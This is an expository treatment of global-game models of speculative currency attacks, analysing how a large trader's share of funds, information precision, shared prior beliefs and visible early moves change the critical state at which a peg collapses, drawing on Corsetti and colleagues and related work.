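The threshold θH is an average of the two benchmarks from the start, weighted by funds. A market of small traders breaks the peg for θ up to 1 − t, and a single trader with all the funds breaks it for θ up to 1. If the large trader holds a share λ of the funds, then θH = λ × 1 + (1 − λ)(1 − t). With t = 0.4, θH is 0.64 if he has a tenth of the funds and 0.80 if he has half. When he has half, an attack at θH consists of his 0.5 plus 60% of the small traders' 0.5, which adds up to 0.80.

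The large trader adds no uncertainty here, but the marginal small trader still doesn't know how many other small traders will attack. This is why the peg doesn't fail at every level of fundamentals up to 1.

### When the large trader is much worse informed

As r tends to zero, the large trader's signal remains nearly exact, but his errors become very large relative to those of the small traders. A small trader at the cutoff is sure that θ is within a few σ of θH. The large trader's probability of attacking barely changes over that range, so she can treat it as fixed at 1 − t.

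The bias comes from the large speculator's own cutoff. At θ = θH, his signal is θH + τη, and he attacks if it is no higher than θH − τG⁻¹(t). He therefore attacks when η is at most −G⁻¹(t), which has probability 1 − t. If t = 0.4, for example, he attacks with probability 0.6.

Suppose first that θH is at most 1 − λ. The marginal trader succeeds if θ is at most θH, unless she needs the large trader and the coin lands on "stay out". Her condition is

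p − tλ/(1 − λ) = t,

so p = t/(1 − λ) and θH = 1 − t. This is the critical state of a market with no large trader at all. When he has a tenth of the funds, for example, she believes with probability 44.4% that θ is at most θH, compared with 40% if there were only small traders. But she also sees an 11.1% chance of needing him, and in 40% of those cases he lets her down, which costs her 4.4 percentage points. The two changes cancel exactly.

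The effects cancel because, near the threshold, the large trader's funds contribute the same amount to the attack on average as they would if small traders held them. In a market of small traders, a share 1 − t of them attack at the critical state. A poorly informed large trader with the same funds attacks with probability 1 − t. His funds move all at once, which helps a small trader when he attacks and hurts her when he doesn't.

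This works only while λ is at most t. If λ is larger, the small traders have less than 1 − t between them and cannot break a peg of that strength alone. Every success then depends on the coin, and the condition is (1 − t)p = t. Hence p = t/(1 − t) and

θH = 1 − (1 − λ)t/(1 − t),

which Corsetti and colleagues write as 1 − t + λt − t²(1 − λ)/(1 − t). With half of the funds in his hands and t = 0.4, it gives 0.667.

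To see why size starts to matter at λ = t, suppose θH were still 0.6 when the large trader has half of the funds. The attack at 0.6 would then be just large enough if a fifth of the small traders joined him, so p would be 0.8. The marginal trader would succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is more than she needs. She and the other small traders would therefore attack on higher signals, until p fell to two thirds.

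### How much size and information add

For t = 0.4, the critical state in the precise-information limit is:

| Large trader's share λ | r tends to 0 | r = 1, normal errors | r tends to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.640 |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.754 | 0.800 |
| 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.853 | 0.880 |

Along each row, θH rises with r. Corsetti and colleagues prove that this information effect is always positive. When r is higher, the large trader is more likely to attack at every θ below θH. A small trader at the old cutoff would then have a higher chance of success than she needs in order to attack, so the cutoff rises, and θH rises with it.

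The gain comes from the small traders' greater confidence that the large trader will attack when they need him. It does not come from his making better use of what he knows, because his own condition does not contain σ and his signal is nearly exact throughout. Less precise signals for the small traders therefore make the peg more fragile if the precision of his signal stays the same, because the small traders become more sure that he will act on θ, even though they are less sure about θ itself.

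The entries down each column show the effect of the large trader's size. A trader with half of the funds raises the critical state θH by at least 0.067, even if his information is relatively poor, and by a further 0.133 if it is relatively good. For a trader with a tenth of the funds, size alone adds nothing, and any effect depends on his information.

θH increases with r, so a large trader does the least damage as r tends to zero. Even then, θH is never below 1 − t, so adding a large trader to a market of small ones never makes the peg safer when signals become very precise. This is what Corsetti and colleagues mean by a globally positive size effect.

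Corsetti and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of making an existing large trader slightly larger. If θH is above 1 − λ, the effect is clearly positive. The value of p does not depend on λ, so moving a small amount of funds to him raises θH by p times that amount, because all of these funds now join the attack at θH, whereas a share p of them would previously have stayed out. If θH is at most 1 − λ, p rises with λ, which works in the opposite direction. They could not determine the sign in general and concluded that the effect might be negligible or even negative. In their numerical example, with normal errors and σ = τ = 0.01, the effect was positive for every λ.

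Their equation does in fact settle the sign. Write k for λ/(1 − λ), and let a be the probability that the large trader stays out when θ is θL. At θH he stays out with probability t, and he is less likely to do so when the peg is weaker, so a is at most t. Differentiating the marginal trader's condition gives

dp/dk ≤ a/(1 − t + a).

Her condition also implies that p − t is the probability that she needs him and he stays out. This is at least ka, because she needs him with probability k and he then stays out with probability a or more. Since dθH/dλ = p − (1 + k)dp/dk, it follows that

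dθH/dλ ≥ (t − a)(1 − t − ka)/(1 − t + a).

Neither factor in the numerator can be negative, because a ≤ t and ka ≤ p − t ≤ 1 − t. So in the precise-information limit, giving the large trader a larger share of the funds never makes the peg safer, whatever the distribution of the errors.

The effect can be very small, though. With r = 1, raising the large speculator's share of the funds from nothing to 10% adds only 0.005 to θH, while raising it to 50% adds 0.154. When he is small, the two critical states are close together even compared with σ. Between them his chance of attacking stays near 1 − t, so he behaves much like the small traders whose money he has taken over. He has to be bigger before the marginal trader needs him at values of θ far enough below θH that he can be relied on to attack. As r tends to infinity, he can be relied on everywhere, and each additional 1% of the funds he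 holds adds 0.004 to θH, starting from the first.

### When attacking is expensive

Corsetti and colleagues state their formulas for a worse-informed large trader without restricting t, but they hold for every λ only if t is at most one half. When t = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, for example, the probability p = t/(1 − t) would be 1.5, which is impossible. The formula for θH gives 0.55, although the large trader can break any peg with θ up to 0.7 by himself.

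The correct value follows from the same equilibrium conditions. Near θH, the large trader now attacks with a probability of only 40%. A small trader who depends on his help needs at least a 60% chance of success to attack, so she stays out even if she is certain that θ is just below θH. She attacks only when θ is low enough that he attacks with a probability of at least 60%. With normal errors, this requires θ to be at least about 0.5τ below θH.

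That distance vanishes as τ shrinks, so x* still converges to θH. But the distance is so much larger than σ that almost no small traders attack when θ equals θH. The large trader then attacks alone, so θH = λ = 0.7.

The same calculation for other shares shows that when t is above one half and r tends to zero, θH is the greater of 1 − t and λ. For t = 0.6:

| λ | Published formula, r tends to 0 | Corrected value, r tends to 0 | r tends to infinity |
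|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The large trader is more dangerous under the corrected formula than under the published one. The global size effect still holds, because the greater of 1 − t and λ is never below 1 − t. The formula for a better-informed large trader holds for any value of the cost t.

### Why the noise matters even as it vanishes

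θH depends on whose signals are more precise, even when all signals are almost perfect. If σ is 0.0001 and τ is 0.001, traders have almost no doubt about θ, but those at the cutoffs are still unsure what the others will do, as in the market of small traders. Dividing both σ and τ by ten changes only the scale of the errors. It doesn't change the probability that the marginal small trader needs the large trader, or the probability that the large trader then fails to attack.

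In their survey, Morris and Shin separate the question of whether a global game has a single outcome as the noise vanishes from the question of whether that outcome is the same for every kind of noise. The theorem of Frankel and colleagues settles the first question, but they also found that the outcome can depend on the kind of noise, even in a game with two players and four actions each. Van Damme and Carlsson had shown that the outcome does not depend on the kind of noise in games with two players and two actions each, even if the players' payoffs are unequal.

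With many players and two actions, the noise does not affect the outcome if all players have the same payoffs and care only about how many others act. Each player then chooses as if every share of others acting were equally likely, as in the market of small traders.

The result holds even when some players are much better informed than others. Morris and Shin show this with three players who each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both others invest, θ − z if one does and θ − 1 if neither does, where z is between 0 and 1. Suppose two of the players observe θ far more accurately than the third. The third expects those two to make the same choice and thinks it very unlikely that exactly one of them will invest, so her belief about how many will invest is far from uniform. Yet as the noise vanishes, all three still invest when θ is above (1 + z)/3, the cutoff that a uniform belief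 would give.

So unequal information does not by itself make the noise matter. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, reached a similar conclusion for a continuum of players divided into groups. The groups can differ in costs, benefits, influence on the total and signal accuracy. Each group has its own cutoff, and players at different cutoffs can have very different beliefs about how many others will act. But the average of these beliefs, weighted by each group's influence on the total, is always uniform.

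The proof uses the distance between each player's signal and her own group's cutoff. Everyone then acts according to whether this distance is above or below zero, as if there were one group. A player who knew only that her distance was zero, and not which group she was in, would have no idea how she ranked among the others, so her belief about the total would be uniform. Since she could be in any of the groups, this uniform belief is also the average of the beliefs at their cutoffs. So if players at one group's cutoff are unusually optimistic about the total, those at the other groups' cutoffs must be correspondingly pessimistic.

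In a currency market where every trader is small and faces the same cost t, the critical state is 1 − t, however well or badly informed each group is. If t = 0.4 and half of the funds belong to small traders with far better information than the rest, the peg fails in states up to 0.6, as it would if everyone were equally informed. If one trader with the same information owned all of those funds, the peg would fail in states up to 0.8.

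A well-informed small trader at her group's cutoff has no idea how many others in the group will attack, since their signals might be slightly above or below hers. An owner at his cutoff knows that if he attacks, he commits all the group's funds. He can therefore ignore the cases in which the group splits, and the averaging argument no longer holds. Sákovics and Steiner note that their model leaves out the influence of large individual players because everyone in it is small.

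### The range that any noise could produce

In *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) found the exact condition under which noise matters when finitely many players choose between two actions. The condition uses one test for "everybody attacks" and another for "nobody attacks". In the first, the players join an attack one at a time, in an order drawn at random, and each expects only those ahead of her to take part. "Everybody attacks" passes if some way of drawing the order makes every player willing to join. In the second, the players all start in the attack and leave one at a time, each expecting those behind her to stay in. "Nobody attacks" passes if some way of drawing the order makes every player willing to leave. Apart from borderline cases, each of these outcomes can arise under some kind of noise if and only if it passes its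 test. If only one passes, the noise does not affect which outcome arises.

They apply it to three players seated in a circle. Suppose acting earns a player 1 if only her left-hand neighbour also acts, 2 if only her right-hand neighbour does, 3 if both do and nothing if neither does. Everyone pays the same cost to act. If the cost is below 4/3, everybody acts under any noise, and if it is above 5/3, nobody does. Between these values, the outcome depends on the noise. All three players are in identical positions, so noise can matter without a large player, as long as payoffs depend on who acts and not just on how many do.

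The same test applies to the currency game if a very large but finite number of small traders replaces the continuum. Suppose t = 0.4, the large trader has half of the funds, and the peg has a strength of 0.8. Small traders with 0.3 of the funds join first, in random order. The large trader joins next, bringing the total to 0.8, and the remaining small traders follow. He is sure of success. A small trader succeeds only if she is behind him in the queue. Small traders hold 0.5 of the funds and 0.2 is behind him, so her chance is 40%, which is just enough to make her willing to join. If the peg were any stronger, more small traders would have to go ahead of him, and the average chance for a small trader would fall below 40%. "Everybody attacks" can therefore be the outcome only if the peg's strength is at most 0.8.

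Suppose everyone starts in the attack and traders leave one at a time in a random order, with θ equal to two thirds. With probability 0.4 the large trader leaves first, when the attack would have succeeded. Otherwise he waits until the small traders still in the attack have just under a sixth of the funds, which is too little for success even with him. He therefore has a 0.4 chance of giving up a successful attack, which makes him just willing to leave. If he leaves first, the small traders cannot break the peg alone, so they lose nothing by leaving too. If he waits, two thirds of them leave while the attack is still large enough to succeed. Each small trader therefore has a 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 chance of giving up a successful attack, and is also just willing to leave. When θ is below two thirds, no random order makes everyone willing to leave, so the peg must fall.

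Corsetti and colleagues' equations gave these same two limits, 0.667 and 0.8, when r tended to zero and to infinity. Their derivation assumed that the traders' errors are independent, but Morris and colleagues' theorem also allows correlated errors, so no pattern of vanishing noise can move the critical state outside this range. The test also confirms the corrected formula at high costs. A large trader who can break the peg alone is never willing to stop attacking, so "nobody attacks" always fails the test when θ is at most λ.

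In *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013) studied supermodular games with finitely many players and the usual regions where one action is dominant. They proved that the equilibrium selected at a given state can depend only on the payoffs at that state and the distribution of the noise. It doesn't matter which economic variable the players observe with error. A modeller who made traders slightly unsure about the cost of attack instead of the strength of the peg would get the same result if the noise distribution were the same.

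An observer who knew t, λ and θ exactly might therefore still be unable to tell whether the peg would fall. When t is at most one half, the outcome depends on the noise over a range of θ whose width is λt for λ up to t, and (1 − λ)t²/(1 − t) for larger λ. This range is widest when the large trader's share, λ, equals the cost of attack, t. If both are 0.4, the critical state could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.76.

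## Noisier signals and shared prior beliefs

When signals are only moderately precise, the two critical states remain distinct. Between them, whether the peg collapses depends on the error in the large trader's signal, so even someone who knew θ exactly could give only a probability of collapse.

### The chance of collapse at each strength

The peg falls for certain up to θL and survives for certain above θH. Between the two it falls if the large trader attacks, which has probability

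G((θH − θ)/τ − G⁻¹(t)).

As before, this is 1 − t at θH and higher for weaker pegs.

With t = 0.4 and λ = 0.3 as before, but signals spread evenly within 0.5 of θ, the equilibrium conditions give θL ≈ 0.505 and θH ≈ 0.681. A market of only small traders breaks the peg for θ up to 0.6, which lies between these two values.

| Strength of the peg, θ | Chance of collapse, small traders only | Chance of collapse with the large trader |
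|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 68% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

The large trader makes collapse less likely at some strengths θ and more likely at others. At θ = 0.55, a market of small traders commits 65% of all funds, which is more than enough to cause a collapse. When the large trader holds 30% of the funds, the remaining small traders use a slightly higher cutoff but commit only 47%, so the attack fails in the 27% of cases where his signal is too high and he stays out. At θ = 0.65, a market of small traders would commit 55% and fail. With the large trader, the attack reaches 70% and succeeds if he joins, which he does 63% of the time.

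Between the critical states, the large speculator attacks with a probability of at least 1 − t. His presence therefore lowers the chance of collapse by at most t in some states and raises it by at least 1 − t in others. An observer who thought every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely would estimate the overall chance of collapse at 60% without him and 62.6% with him.

### Bounds that hold for any noise

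Corsetti and colleagues could not say in general whether a large trader makes collapse more likely, because that depends on θ and on where the critical states lie relative to 1 − t. They did find limits on both critical states for any σ and τ. Their Proposition 6 amounts to

1 − t < θH < 1 − t + λt,

1 − λ − t ≤ θL ≤ min{1 − λ, 1 − t + λt}.

(The paper gives each lower bound as the smaller of two expressions, but the one shown here is always the smaller.) θH is therefore always above 1 − t, and the large trader always makes the peg more fragile at some strengths. θL can be above or below 1 − t. In the earlier example, with signals spread within 0.01 of θ, θL was 0.656, so the large trader did not lower the chance of collapse at any strength.

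Their proof supports tighter bounds than the ones they state. Let p again be the marginal small trader's probability that θ is at most θH, so that θH = 1 − (1 − λ)p. If the large trader were certain to attack whenever she needed him, her chance of success would be p. He is not certain to, so p must be greater than t. But he attacks with a probability of more than 1 − t when she needs him, so her chance of success is more than (1 − t)p, and p must be less than t/(1 − t). She also needs him with a probability of less than λ/(1 − λ), which keeps p below t/(1 − λ). Hence

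θH > 1 − t and θH > 1 − (1 − λ)t/(1 − t).

For t up to one half, the greater of these is the critical state in the precise-information limit when the large trader is much worse informed, and the upper bound is the critical state when he is much better informed. The two closed forms therefore enclose θH however noisy the signals are. If t = 0.4 and the large trader holds half of the funds, θH always lies between 0.667 and 0.8. The same reasoning improves the bound on θL. The marginal trader's probability that the attack succeeds without the large trader must be less than t, so θL is greater than (1 − λ)(1 − t).

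The upper bound on θH is the threshold that would result if a block of traders always attacked. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study a protest in which some citizens are partisans who attack whatever their signals show, and the other citizens know how many partisans there are. They compare the partisans to the large trader. If the partisans are a share λ of the population and attacking costs t, their equations imply that the regime falls for θ up to λ + (1 − λ)(1 − t) = 1 − t + λt, at any level of noise. A large trader with the same share threatens the regime less because he might not attack.

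### Can a large trader make the others more cautious?

Corsetti and colleagues used numerical solutions to find how small traders respond when noise does not vanish. They gave the large trader half of the funds, made all errors normal and equally large, and computed the small traders' cutoff, x*, over a wide range of noise for t = 0.4 and t = 0.6. In both cases, the cutoff was higher with the large trader than without him at every level of noise.

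One of the journal's referees suspected that a large trader would not always embolden the small traders. His presence makes coordination easier, which should encourage them to attack. But if he is poorly informed, his choice will often differ from theirs, which might make coordination harder than it would be without him. The small traders would then attack on fewer signals.

Corsetti and colleagues tested the conjecture with a small σ and a large τ, and called the results inconclusive. In this case, a large trader with a share of at most t does not change the limiting critical state, so as σ went to zero, any difference in x* was of the same order as σ and smaller than the error of their calculations. When they kept both σ and τ away from zero, x* was higher with the large trader in every case they tried. They left the question open, though they did not doubt that extreme parameter values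 would produce some kind of counterexample.

The equilibrium conditions settle the question if τ is made very large. The large trader's signal is then almost worthless, and he attacks with probability 1 − t whatever θ is. Write pL and pH for the marginal small trader's probabilities that θ is at most θL and at most θH. She is indifferent when

t·pL + (1 − t)·pH = t.

Combining this with the definitions of the two critical states gives

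x* = 1 − t − σ[tF⁻¹(pL) + (1 − t)F⁻¹(pH)].

Without the large trader, the cutoff was 1 − t − σF⁻¹(t). Since t is the weighted average of pL and pH, the two cutoffs differ only if F⁻¹ is curved. If errors are uniformly distributed, F⁻¹ is a straight line and the large trader has no effect on x*. If errors are normal, F⁻¹ curves upwards above one half and downwards below it. When attacking is expensive, this curvature raises the average in brackets and so lowers x*.

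With normal errors, σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the small traders' cutoffs are:

| Cost of attack t | No large trader | Large trader equally well informed (τ = 1) | Large trader almost uninformed (τ very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.853 | 0.897 | 0.859 |
| 0.6 | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | −0.642 | −0.621 | −0.655 |

So the referee was right, at least for expensive attacks. This holds even if the large trader has some information. At t = 0.8, the cutoff is already about −0.652 when τ = 10.

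To see where the caution comes from, suppose t = 0.8 and the small traders keep their old cutoff of −0.642. Without a large trader, the peg falls in states up to 0.2. With one, it falls in states up to about 0.56 if he attacks, which happens 20% of the time, and up to about 0.11 if he does not. The marginal trader's signal is far below all of these numbers, so she considers states just below 0.2 more likely than states further above it. Her chance of success falls by 2.0 percentage points because the peg now usually survives between 0.11 and 0.2, and rises by only 1.7 because it sometimes falls between 0.2 and 0.56. Overall, her chance drops from 80% to 79.7%, so she stays out.

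The effect is very small, and it does not make the peg safer overall. In this extreme case, the lower chance of collapse at weak states exactly offsets the higher chance at strong ones, so the observer who thinks every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely still puts the chance of collapse at 1 − t.

### When traders start from a shared belief

So far, traders have known nothing about θ before seeing their signals. Suppose instead that they all start with the same belief, perhaps from a public announcement, that θ is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. A trader who sees x then estimates θ as a weighted average of x and m, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

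In a market of small traders with normal errors, the critical-mass condition still gives x* = θ* + σΦ⁻¹(θ*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Putting this into the marginal trader's new beliefs and setting her chance of success equal to t gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σ/s²)(θ* − m) − √(1 + σ²/s²) Φ⁻¹(t).

If s is very large, this becomes θ* = 1 − t, as before. Otherwise the critical state also depends on what traders expected θ to be. With t = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the peg falls for θ up to 0.74 if they expected 0.4, but only up to 0.45 if they expected 0.8. Pessimistic traders can therefore bring down a peg that would have survived if they had been optimistic, even though the standard deviation of each trader's own signal is a third of that of the shared belief. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a review of global games for the Bundesbank, Anand and König (2026) accordingly tell policymakers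 that fragility depends on how information and beliefs are structured as well as on weak fundamentals.

If the shared belief is precise enough, the equation can have more than one solution. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is at least √(2π), about 2.5, while the right-hand side has slope σ/s². If σ/s² is at most √(2π), there is one critical state whatever m is. If it is larger, there are three for some values of m. With t = 0.4, σ = 0.1, s = 0.15 and m = 0.55, there are three equilibria, in which the peg falls in states up to 0.02, 0.46 and 0.99 respectively.

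Under the flat prior, a trader could not infer her rank among the others from her signal, so the marginal trader had the same beliefs about the size of the attack wherever the cutoff was. With a shared prior belief, her beliefs about the attack depend on the cutoff, so more than one cutoff can be an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where the peg falls for θ up to 0.99, the marginal trader's signal is about 1.21. She thinks this is probably too high, estimates θ at 1.01, and so expects most of the others to have lower signals than hers and attack. In the equilibrium where the peg falls only for θ up to 0.02, her signal is about −0.19. She thinks this is too low, estimates θ at 0.04, and so expects most of the others to have higher signals and stay out.

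Several equilibria are possible even when the public information is noisier than the private information. When σ = 0.1, they are possible if s is below about 0.2. When σ = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.063, which is still six times as noisy as the private signals. A public signal has more influence than its precision alone would give it because every trader knows that the others have seen it too. Bannier (2003), in *Privacy or Publicity*, describes this as a dual role, in which public information informs traders about the fundamentals and also serves as a focal point for their beliefs. The result is now standard, and Malis and Smith (2022) start from it in a model of rebellion where the public signal is a foreign power's diplomatic support for a government.

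A message can reach everyone without having this effect. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's game, a regime and an opposition leader both know θ and spend money to shift the average of the citizens' private signals, up for the regime and down for the opposition. The citizens start from a flat prior, see only their own signals and take them at face value, so they have no common number to coordinate on. Lukyanov and Makhmudova find that, at the point of collapse, the regime spends nothing on propaganda, while the opposition spends more when the citizens' signals are more precise. The citizens' naivety matters because, if they tried to undo the bias, they would have to work out what each side would say at every θ. A government's measures against an attack can also reveal information. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds that when private information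 is imprecise, such signalling helps a policymaker with strong fundamentals and hurts one with weak fundamentals.

### Pessimistic and optimistic markets

Bannier (2005), in *Big elephants in small ponds*, found that a large trader's effect on the peg also depends on the market's shared belief about fundamentals. If the market believes they are weak, a larger trader makes a crisis more likely, while giving him more precise information makes it less likely. In an optimistic market, both effects reverse. She concluded that a large trader need not make markets more aggressive, in contrast to the earlier finding that his size and information both raise the risk of a crisis.

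Adding the normal prior to Corsetti and colleagues' game produces the same signs and shows where they come from. The simplest case is one in which the small traders' signals are nearly exact, while the large trader's error τ is not small compared with s. The small traders then have no use for the prior, but he does. He attacks if his signal and the prior together give the peg at least a probability t of falling. At the critical state θH, he therefore attacks with probability

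q = Φ((τ/s²)(θH − m) − √(1 + τ²/s²) Φ⁻¹(t)).

Under a flat prior, q was always 1 − t. Here, q is higher if the market expected a peg well below θH, because pessimism makes the speculator attack on signals he would otherwise have thought too high. If the market expected a strong peg, q is lower.

As long as the small traders have enough money to break the peg without him, the marginal trader's condition gives

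θH = (1 − λ)(1 − t) + λq.

Without a large trader, a share 1 − t of the small traders' funds would join the attack at the critical state. The large trader replaces some of the small traders' funds with funds that join with probability q. Giving him more funds therefore makes the peg more fragile if q is greater than 1 − t, and safer if q is smaller.

With t = 0.4 and s = 0.25, a market that expects θ to be 0.4 and one that expects it to be 0.8 behave as follows:

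| Large trader | Critical state, market expects 0.4 | Chance of crisis | Critical state, market expects 0.8 | Chance of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 79% | 0.600 | 21% |
| 10% of funds, τ = 0.25 | 0.630 | 82% | 0.569 | 18% |
| 20% of funds, τ = 0.25 | 0.664 | 85% | 0.526 | 14% |
| 20% of funds, τ = 0.1 | 0.628 | 82% | 0.573 | 18% |

The chance of crisis is the probability, under the shared belief, that θ is at or below the critical state. In the pessimistic market, a large trader with 20% of the funds and τ = 0.25 attacks 92% of the time at the critical state. If he sees a signal of 0.664, he gives it and the market's estimate of 0.4 equal weight and estimates θ at 0.53, so he thinks the peg is much weaker than it is. In the optimistic market, he attacks only 23% of the time at the critical state. The small traders know that θ is close to the critical state and would like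 his help, but they also know that he will probably overestimate the peg's strength and not attack.

Better information makes him rely less on the market's prior beliefs. When τ falls from 0.25 to 0.1, he attacks 74% of the time in the pessimistic market and 46% in the optimistic one. Both numbers move towards the 60% that a flat prior would give. More precise information therefore makes an attack less likely when the market was too pessimistic and more likely when it was too optimistic.

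These results differ from those of Corsetti and colleagues because traders share an informative prior. With a flat prior, traders have no common expectation before their signals arrive, so there is no sentiment for a large trader to follow. Once his signal is much more precise than the prior, the prior stops mattering to him and the earlier results return. For a trader with 20% of the funds, θH is 0.60 in either market if his error is much smaller than s but still much larger than the small traders' errors. It rises to 0.68 if his error is also much smaller than theirs. As his information improves, the peg in the pessimistic market therefore becomes safer at first, then more fragile than it was at the start. In the optimistic market, the peg becomes more fragile throughout.

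The reversed size effect disappears in the same way when the large trader sees θ almost exactly. He then attacks whenever his help would be enough to break the peg, whatever the market expected, so giving him more funds makes the peg more fragile in both markets. A large trader therefore calms an optimistic market only if his own information is poor enough for him to share its optimism.

Sentiment can also determine whether a central bank gains by publishing what it knows. In an empirical study of the Mexican currency crisis, Bannier concluded that the central bank's policy of withholding information was harmful because the market was generally optimistic. This fits the formula for small traders. If these traders expect a peg stronger than the critical state, making that shared belief more precise lowers the critical state, so the peg survives at more values of θ.

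## When the large trader moves first and is seen

So far, the small traders have known how much money the large trader controls and how good his information is, but have had to guess whether he will attack. In practice, other traders often notice when a large trader starts selling. Corsetti and colleagues therefore study another version of their game, in which traders can see what others have done before deciding.

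### Why the large trader goes first

Funds, signals and payoffs are the same as before, but traders now have two periods in which to attack before the government decides whether to keep the peg. Everyone receives a signal at the start of period 1. Each trader can attack only once and cannot undo the attack. At the start of period 2, everyone sees who attacked in period 1. Payoffs arrive at the end and do not depend on when a trader attacked. Corsetti and colleagues suggest thinking of the gap between the periods as just long enough for traders to notice a move and respond.

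A small trader gains nothing by attacking in period 1, because her funds are too small to influence anyone. She loses nothing by waiting, and she can then see what the large trader did before she decides, so she waits.

The large trader can predict that no small trader will move before he does, so he would learn nothing by waiting. If he attacks early, the small traders will see it and be more willing to join him. Therefore, if he attacks at all, he attacks in period 1.

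Suppose t = 0.4 and the large trader has half the funds but is poorly informed compared with the small traders. An early attack breaks pegs of strength up to 0.8, as derived below. If he waited until period 2 to attack, the small traders would already have assumed he was staying out. Few would attack a peg stronger than 0.3, so he could break pegs only up to 0.5, the size of his own funds.

The small traders have a weaker incentive to wait than the large trader has to move early. Their incentive depends entirely on waiting being free, so even a modest cost of delay could lead them to trade sooner.

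### A cutoff for each thing the small traders might see

A small trader now needs two cutoffs. Call them xA, which she uses if the large trader has attacked, and xR, which she uses if he has refrained. The critical states keep their meaning. If he attacks, the peg falls when θ is at most θH, and if he refrains, it falls when θ is at most θL. An equilibrium in trigger strategies has to satisfy five conditions:

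Pr(θ ≤ θH | y = y*) = t

Pr(θ ≤ θH | y ≤ y*, x = xA) = t

Pr(θ ≤ θL | y > y*, x = xR) = t

λ + (1 − λ)F((xA − θH)/σ) = θH

(1 − λ)F((xR − θL)/σ) = θL

The top line is the large trader's indifference condition, which is the same as in the simultaneous game and again gives y* = θH − τG⁻¹(t). The next two lines are the small traders' indifference conditions after the large trader attacks and after he refrains. A small trader now combines her own signal with what she can infer about his from his move. The last two lines are the conditions for the attack to be just large enough to succeed at each critical state.

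Either of the small traders' conditions may have no solution. If a small trader's chance of success after the large trader attacks is above t whatever her signal, she always joins, and xA is infinite. If her chance of success after the large trader holds back is below t whatever her signal, she never attacks, and xR is minus infinity.

When moves were simultaneous, small traders used a single cutoff x* whether or not the large trader attacked, so changing it moved θH and θL in the same direction. When they see the large trader's move first, they can use two cutoffs. They can attack more readily if the large trader has attacked, which raises θH, and less readily if the large trader has not, which lowers θL.

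### A leader who knows far more than his followers

Suppose the large trader is much better informed than the small traders, so that σ/τ tends to infinity. He attacks when his signal is at most y*, and the gap between y* and θH is very small compared with the errors in the small traders' signals. A small trader who sees him attack can therefore be almost certain that θ is at most θH and that the attack will succeed, so her own signal hardly matters. She joins because her chance of success is close to 1, which is more than t.

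Every other small trader reasons the same way, so all the funds in the market go into the attack. These funds total 1, so θH = 1. If the large trader refrains, the small traders infer that θ is above 1 and that no attack could succeed. They all stay out, and θL = 0.

In Proposition 7 of Corsetti and colleagues' paper, the large trader's cutoff becomes y* = 1 − τG⁻¹(t), the same as that of a single trader who owns all the funds. The result does not depend on his share λ, so a well-informed leader with 1% of the market has the same effect as one with 90%.

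In economics, herding means copying people who moved earlier and disregarding one's own information. Dasgupta's *Social Learning with Payoff Complementarities* (1999) studies herding among players who also want to coordinate. Corsetti and colleagues compare their result to the "strong herding equilibrium" in his model, where followers ignore their own information completely.

If the large trader's advantage is finite, the small traders still give some weight to their own signals. With normal errors and t = 0.4, a small trader whose errors are twice as large as the large trader's follows him into an attack unless her signal is more than 1.9σ above θH. If her errors are ten times as large as his, the threshold rises to almost 10σ above θH. In both cases, she sometimes joins an attack even though her own signal suggests the peg is unbreakable.

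### A leader who knows far less

If σ/τ tends to zero instead, then, as in the simultaneous game, the large trader is almost equally likely to attack at every θ that a small trader considers possible. She therefore learns almost nothing new about θ from his attack, but she does learn that his funds are committed.

After an attack, she treats θ as she would have without him. Her condition becomes

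F((θH − xA)/σ) = t,

so at θH a share 1 − t of the small traders attack. Adding his funds to theirs gives

θH = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − t) = 1 − t + λt.

After restraint, the same share of small traders attack at the critical state, but without his funds, which gives

θL = (1 − λ)(1 − t).

Proposition 8 covers the case where the large trader moves first and the small traders see his move. After he moves, the small traders play a coordination game like the one in a market without a large trader, except that they hold 1 − λ of the funds and he has already contributed either λ or nothing to the attack. With t = 0.4 and half of the funds in his hands, the peg falls for fundamentals up to 0.8 if he attacks and up to 0.3 if he does not.

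If the large trader's signals are also becoming exact, a low σ/τ is not enough for the formula for θL to hold. He would almost certainly attack a peg of strength 0.3. If he refrains, either he has made an enormous error or the peg is stronger than the small traders think, so they begin to doubt their own signals. With normal errors, τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, θL is about 0.18 instead of 0.3, even though his errors are a hundred times larger than theirs. To get 0.3, σ has to be small even compared with τ². The lower θL has almost no effect on how often the peg falls, because he hardly ever refrains when θ is that low.

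### What being seen adds

In the precise-information limit, θH is again the strength up to which the peg collapses. With t = 0.4, it is:

| | λ = 0.5, worse informed | λ = 0.5, better informed | λ = 0.1, worse informed | λ = 0.1, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large trader | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Simultaneous moves | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| Large trader moves first | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 1.000 |

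For each λ, an unseen large trader with good information has the same effect as a visible one with poor information, since both give θH = 1 − t + λt. In both cases, a small trader at her cutoff does not have to worry that the large trader will fail to attack a peg he could help break, because she can predict his move if he is well informed and see it if he goes first. She is uncertain only about how many other small traders will attack.

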